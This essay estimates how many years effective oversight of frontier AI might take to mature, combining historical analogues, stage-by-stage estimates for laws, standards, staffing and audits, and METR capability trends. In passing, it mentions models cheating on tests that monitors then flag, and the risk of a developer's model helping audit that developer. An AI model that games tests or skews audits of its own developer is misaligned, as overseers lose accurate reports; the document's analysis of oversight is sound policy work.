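In aviation, a sustained fall in deaths came 13 to 29 years after the first law. In nuclear power, a clear improvement came about 40 years after the 1954 act. If effective oversight of frontier AI took 13 to 40 years from the AI Act's adoption, it would arrive between 2037 and 2064. This range is based on three technologies, two of which spread slowly by today's standards.

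### The cases that history leaves out

People compare AI with aviation and nuclear power because both ended up with strong regulators. Technologies that never got one are unlikely to be chosen for such comparisons, so these examples provide little evidence of how often strong oversight develops.

Leaving out unfinished cases also distorts the averages. Suppose four technologies got effective rules after 5, 10, 15 and 20 years, and five others still have none after 40. The finished cases average 12.5 years, but the median for all nine is more than 40. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* faced this problem when it measured how long China, the EU, Britain and the United States took to pass binding rules after six AI milestones. Britain and the United States had too few finished cases by the end of 2025 to have a median. China's median was 10.2 months in one version of the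 analysis and 31 in another that grouped the same milestones differently, so the sample is too small for more than a rough comparison.

The bias can also run the other way, because some technologies needed no regulator of their own. *Technological Innovations and Endogenous Changes in U.S. Legal Institutions, 1790-1920* describes how courts and insurers, as well as regulators, adapted to railways, telegraphs and cars. Profits from high-frequency trading in American shares fell by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2012 without any major new law, and the 2013 notes suggested that regulation might come too late to matter. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general legal principles can already handle new technologies, while special statutes are fragile and protect established companies. If that is right, effective oversight does not depend on a frontier AI law. California's suit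 against OpenAI gives the argument some support, since it relies on old law. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for the worst dangers of frontier AI.

### Where the four components stand

The second method starts from what oversight still lacks in December 2026. Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

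| Component | Existence | Capacity | Authority | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | In 11 countries by one count, and the EU | Growing in Britain, weak in the United States | Only the EU's AI Office | Developers have repaired flaws, but no institute is known to have delayed a release |
| Legislation | EU, China, South Korea and three US states | Enforcement offices are new and small | In force in the EU and California, due in New York in January | No known change to a release in the West, although the US government halted two models under an export law |
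| Technical standards | Management standards, but none that limits a frontier model's dangers | Committees take years, and the EU has not requested a frontier standard | None for frontier models | Little evidence |
| Independent audits | Mostly at the lowest assurance level | Enough for perhaps half of the developers | No Western law requires a full audit | Clearer public reports |

No component has reached all four stages. Institutes and audits have some effect without authority, while the laws have authority without much visible effect.

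### Adding up the remaining stages

The table below estimates, in months, what the United States would need from January 2027. Several durations are guesses.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a federal law | 6 | 18 | 36 | The middle is about what the EU and California took for frontier rules, and the high is the EU's time from its first proposal |
| Write standards | 9 | 24 | 60 | The EU's code of practice, its first harmonised AI standard, and its usual pace including the formal request |
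| Hire and train staff | 12 | 24 | 36 | Britain's institute needed about three years to pass 100 technical staff, and the rest is a guess |
| Complete a first round of audits | 6 | 12 | 24 | Twice-yearly or yearly audits, with a guess for the high |
| Correct the faults that the audits reveal | 6 | 24 | 60 | Guesses, though Congress took 26 months to act after the first 737 MAX crash |

The low figure for audits comes from the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. That draft would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

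Some stages can overlap. Engineers can write standards while an agency recruits, but audits can't start until there is a standard and people trained to apply it, and nobody can correct faults until auditors find them.

| Order of work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage at a time | 39 months | 102 months | 216 months |
| Standards and hiring together, once the law passes | 30 months | 78 months | 180 months |
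| Standards and hiring begin while Congress debates | 24 months | 60 months | 144 months |

If work on standards and hiring proceed at the same time after the law passes, effective oversight would arrive in mid-2029, mid-2033 or early 2042. Starting both earlier would move the middle date up by 18 months, to the beginning of 2032. Congress could fund that early start by giving the Commerce Department's AI centre enough money to hire testers, even if it agreed on nothing else.

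The low total of 30 months assumes no delays, which is rare for large projects. The EU allowed 23 months for its standards, and the first one took about 41. If the five stages overran by the same factor, they would take 53 months and end in mid-2031. It is unlikely that all five will take as long as their high estimates unless a single cause, such as a hostile administration, slows them all.

The EU already has its law but lacks a frontier standard. At the faster pace, that standard could exist in early 2030, and adding the middle figures for audits and corrections gives early 2033. The two middle dates nearly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both rest on the same guesses.

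These dates are earlier than the range history suggests, 2037 to 2064, partly because they are for an easier target. A regulator that has fixed the faults from its first audits has begun to change what developers do. Aviation took much longer to produce a large, lasting fall in deaths.

### One law set against the growth in capability

Suppose Congress passes a law in June 2027 and most duties start 18 months later, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The duties would begin around the end of 2028, the first yearly audits would finish around the end of 2029, and two years of corrections would last until the end of 2031. If the standards were late, developers would have duties from 2028 that nobody could check properly.

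The models will change in the meantime. METR measures their progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times during an 18-month delay, a 32-fold increase. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but if it did, the time horizon of the best public models would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to roughly 3,300 hours by the end of 2028, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

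Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to how much AI's time horizon grows. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 196 days over the longer record. At those rates, the horizon would grow 18-fold or 7-fold in 18 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% change would put growth over 18 months anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

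The meaning of the multiple is less certain than its size. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. The tasks are mostly in software, computers can score them automatically, and the human times come from people new to the project. Equal multiples also do not always represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship was steadier for longer tasks, so this affects the early part of the trend more than the current part.

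*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts were 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real work improved at the benchmark's pace, it would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. But according to Naam, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. If that slower growth continues, overseers have considerably more time than the benchmark suggests.

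### Why calendar years may be the wrong unit

At METR's rate, the middle estimate of 78 months allows for almost 22 doublings, or an increase of more than three million times. That number isn't a sound basis for planning, but it shows that it makes little sense to combine a fixed number of years with the present trend. An institution designed for the models of 2026 would be supervising something very different in 2033.

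AI progress is also speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating the company's own research. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If a law takes two years to pass at double that earlier rate of progress, capabilities would advance as much in that time as they would have in four years before.

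Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In that case, effective oversight would come too late even on the low estimate. The calculation depends on the acceleration continuing to compound without running into limits, which is much less certain than the doubling METR observed.

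A more useful measure may be how far models advance before overseers can respond. If a regulator takes 18 months to replace a test, the horizon grows 32-fold in that time, but if it takes one month, the horizon grows by about a fifth. So a two-year-old office could keep up better than one with decades of experience and a slow procedure for changing its rules. Some steps, such as public consultations and elections, will still take calendar time however good AI gets.

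### What could speed maturation up or slow it down

Governments can base much of their AI oversight on existing laws and institutions. The EU based much of the AI Act on its data protection law, and Italy used that law to restrict ChatGPT about 120 days after its release. New York copied California, and the proposed board to supervise AI auditors follows the existing one for accountants. Aviation's first regulators had fewer models to copy. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* also attributes delay in AI mainly to the lack of ready institutions. It gives a median of about 67 months for AI, against 12 to 36 months for approving a new type of aircraft. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since approving one product under an established regulator is much easier than creating the regulator.

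The small number of frontier developers also helps, because a few voluntary agreements can cover most of the industry. Open-weight models weaken this advantage, however.

AI could do some of the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to monitor systems continuously and to summarise material too sensitive for a developer to hand over. METR already uses language models to flag runs in which a model may have cheated on a test, and several people then check the flagged runs. The gain depends on how much of the work people must still do. If an audit takes 40 person-months and AI cuts the time needed for half of the work by 90%, the audit would take 22 person-months, and the same auditors could cover almost twice as many developers. Automating that half completely would only double their output.

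The other half may be hard to automate. When METR asked models to design new tests, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. An auditor needs the same kind of judgement to decide what a test has missed and whether a developer's reasoning is sound. Asking a developer's model to help audit that developer is also risky.

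Rivalry between countries probably encouraged the EU and China to write rules early, but in the United States opponents of regulation use China as a reason to wait. Rivalry also makes developers and governments more secretive. When METR studied Anthropic's research, it could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on a question that could determine how much time governments have.

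Models also change so fast that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues warn. A regulator that must repeat its work so often has less time to learn from it. Expertise is scarce for much the same reason as in 1838, because the people who know frontier models best can usually earn more by building them.

Being able to borrow from existing institutions and having few developers to regulate help most with passing a law and setting up an agency. Scarce expertise and changing models mainly slow the audits and corrections that come afterwards. Frontier AI could therefore keep getting its first laws faster than older technologies did, but take nearly as long to make those laws work.

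### Whether history is a guide at all

Any lesson drawn from other technologies is open to the objection that AI is too different. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) tested four popular comparisons and found that none fits AI completely.

| Technology | What it shares with AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
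| Nuclear technology | Civilian and military uses, high cost of entry, possible catastrophe | Inspectors can track uranium and test explosions, while a finished AI model is a set of files |
| Internet | A digital product that developed mainly for civilian use | Few people saw a danger to human safety at the start |
| Encryption | Software that is hard to contain, with military and commercial uses | The government developed it first, and the dangers were smaller |
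| Genetic engineering | Researchers themselves warned of the risks | Scientists broadly agreed on the risks, and the work involved physical samples under strict rules |

These differences affect the timing. Genetic engineers voluntarily stopped some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. They were a small community discussing a narrow set of technical risks. When human gene editing later raised ethical questions and attracted much more money, agreement broke down. AI developers in 2026 look more like the people involved in human gene editing, so the three-year lag in the first table is probably a poor guide.

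Oversight can weaken over time, as it did with encryption. In 1979 the US National Security Agency began working with academics on which research needed a security review, and for a while both sides accepted the result. As banks and online shops came to depend on encryption, the agreement collapsed, and by about 2000 the government had largely dismantled its export controls.

Vermeer repeats a warning from an earlier study of nuclear arms control that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Vermeer still draws comparisons, but matches them to the kind of AI that emerges. If dangerous AI needs great resources and hardware that inspectors can track, the nuclear model is useful. If it is cheap to build but still dangerous, governments should look to genetic engineering and avoid the mistakes made with encryption. If the risks are small, the Internet's light private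 governance may be enough.

Frontier AI currently most resembles the nuclear case, because the leading systems need costly data centres. International nuclear safeguards took about 15 years to build capacity and 35 to detect a false declaration, which supports the longer estimates, at least for agreements between rival governments. Cheaper training and open-weight models could make AI more like genetic engineering, where rules can be adopted quickly but break down just as quickly.

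Without comparisons, the estimate would be guesswork. The stage-by-stage method also relies on past cases, but closer ones, such as the EU's code and Britain's institute, and it is the better guide to the next few years. The older technologies are more useful for estimating how long a working system takes to reduce harm, since frontier AI has no record of that yet.

### What one more year adds

The benefit of an extra year before transformative AI depends on how mature oversight is when that AI arrives. On the middle schedule, with standards and hiring starting after the law passes, the timing of the steps would be roughly as follows.

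| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | Congress passes a law |
| Mid-2030 | Standards and trained staff are in place |
| Mid-2031 | Auditors finish their first round |
| Mid-2033 | Developers and regulators have corrected the main faults |

If transformative AI arrived in early 2029, another year would bring more staff and better drafts but no finished audit. If it arrived in mid-2030, another year would leave time for a full round of audits before such systems were in use. By 2040, another year would mostly bring refinements.

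A simple S-shaped curve puts numbers on this pattern. As in the model of crises, S is the number of dangerous releases out of ten that oversight would stop:

S(t) = 10 / (1 + 9e^(−kt))

Oversight initially covers one release in ten, t is the time in years, and k sets the speed of growth. With k = 0.6, coverage takes about seven years to rise from one release in ten to nine in ten, which is close to the middle estimate. These numbers are illustrative, and k is the same in years with a crisis as in years without one.

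| Maturity | Releases stopped at the start of the year | Gain over the year | Gain if oversight also loses 10% of its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 in 10 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 5 in 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Late | 9 in 10 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The middle year is worth the most because the parts of oversight start to support one another. A standard written two years earlier becomes useful once trained auditors can apply it, and their findings matter once a regulator can act on them. In the early year, standards, auditors and regulators each still lack the others. In the late year, oversight already catches most ordinary failures, and the remaining ones are hard to find.

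The last column uses the same 10% yearly loss as the model of crises. A 10% loss is larger for a mature system than for a new one, so a mature system can weaken even in a year when it makes some improvements. The FAA, for example, was an established regulator that weakened before the 737 MAX crashes.

If the share of releases under effective oversight takes 15 years to rise from one in ten to nine in ten, as in the high estimate, it rises by only about 7 percentage points in its fastest year. The extra year also helps more if capability growth slows during it. If developers keep doubling the time horizon every 3.6 months, the institutions gain 12 months of practice while the horizon grows about tenfold.
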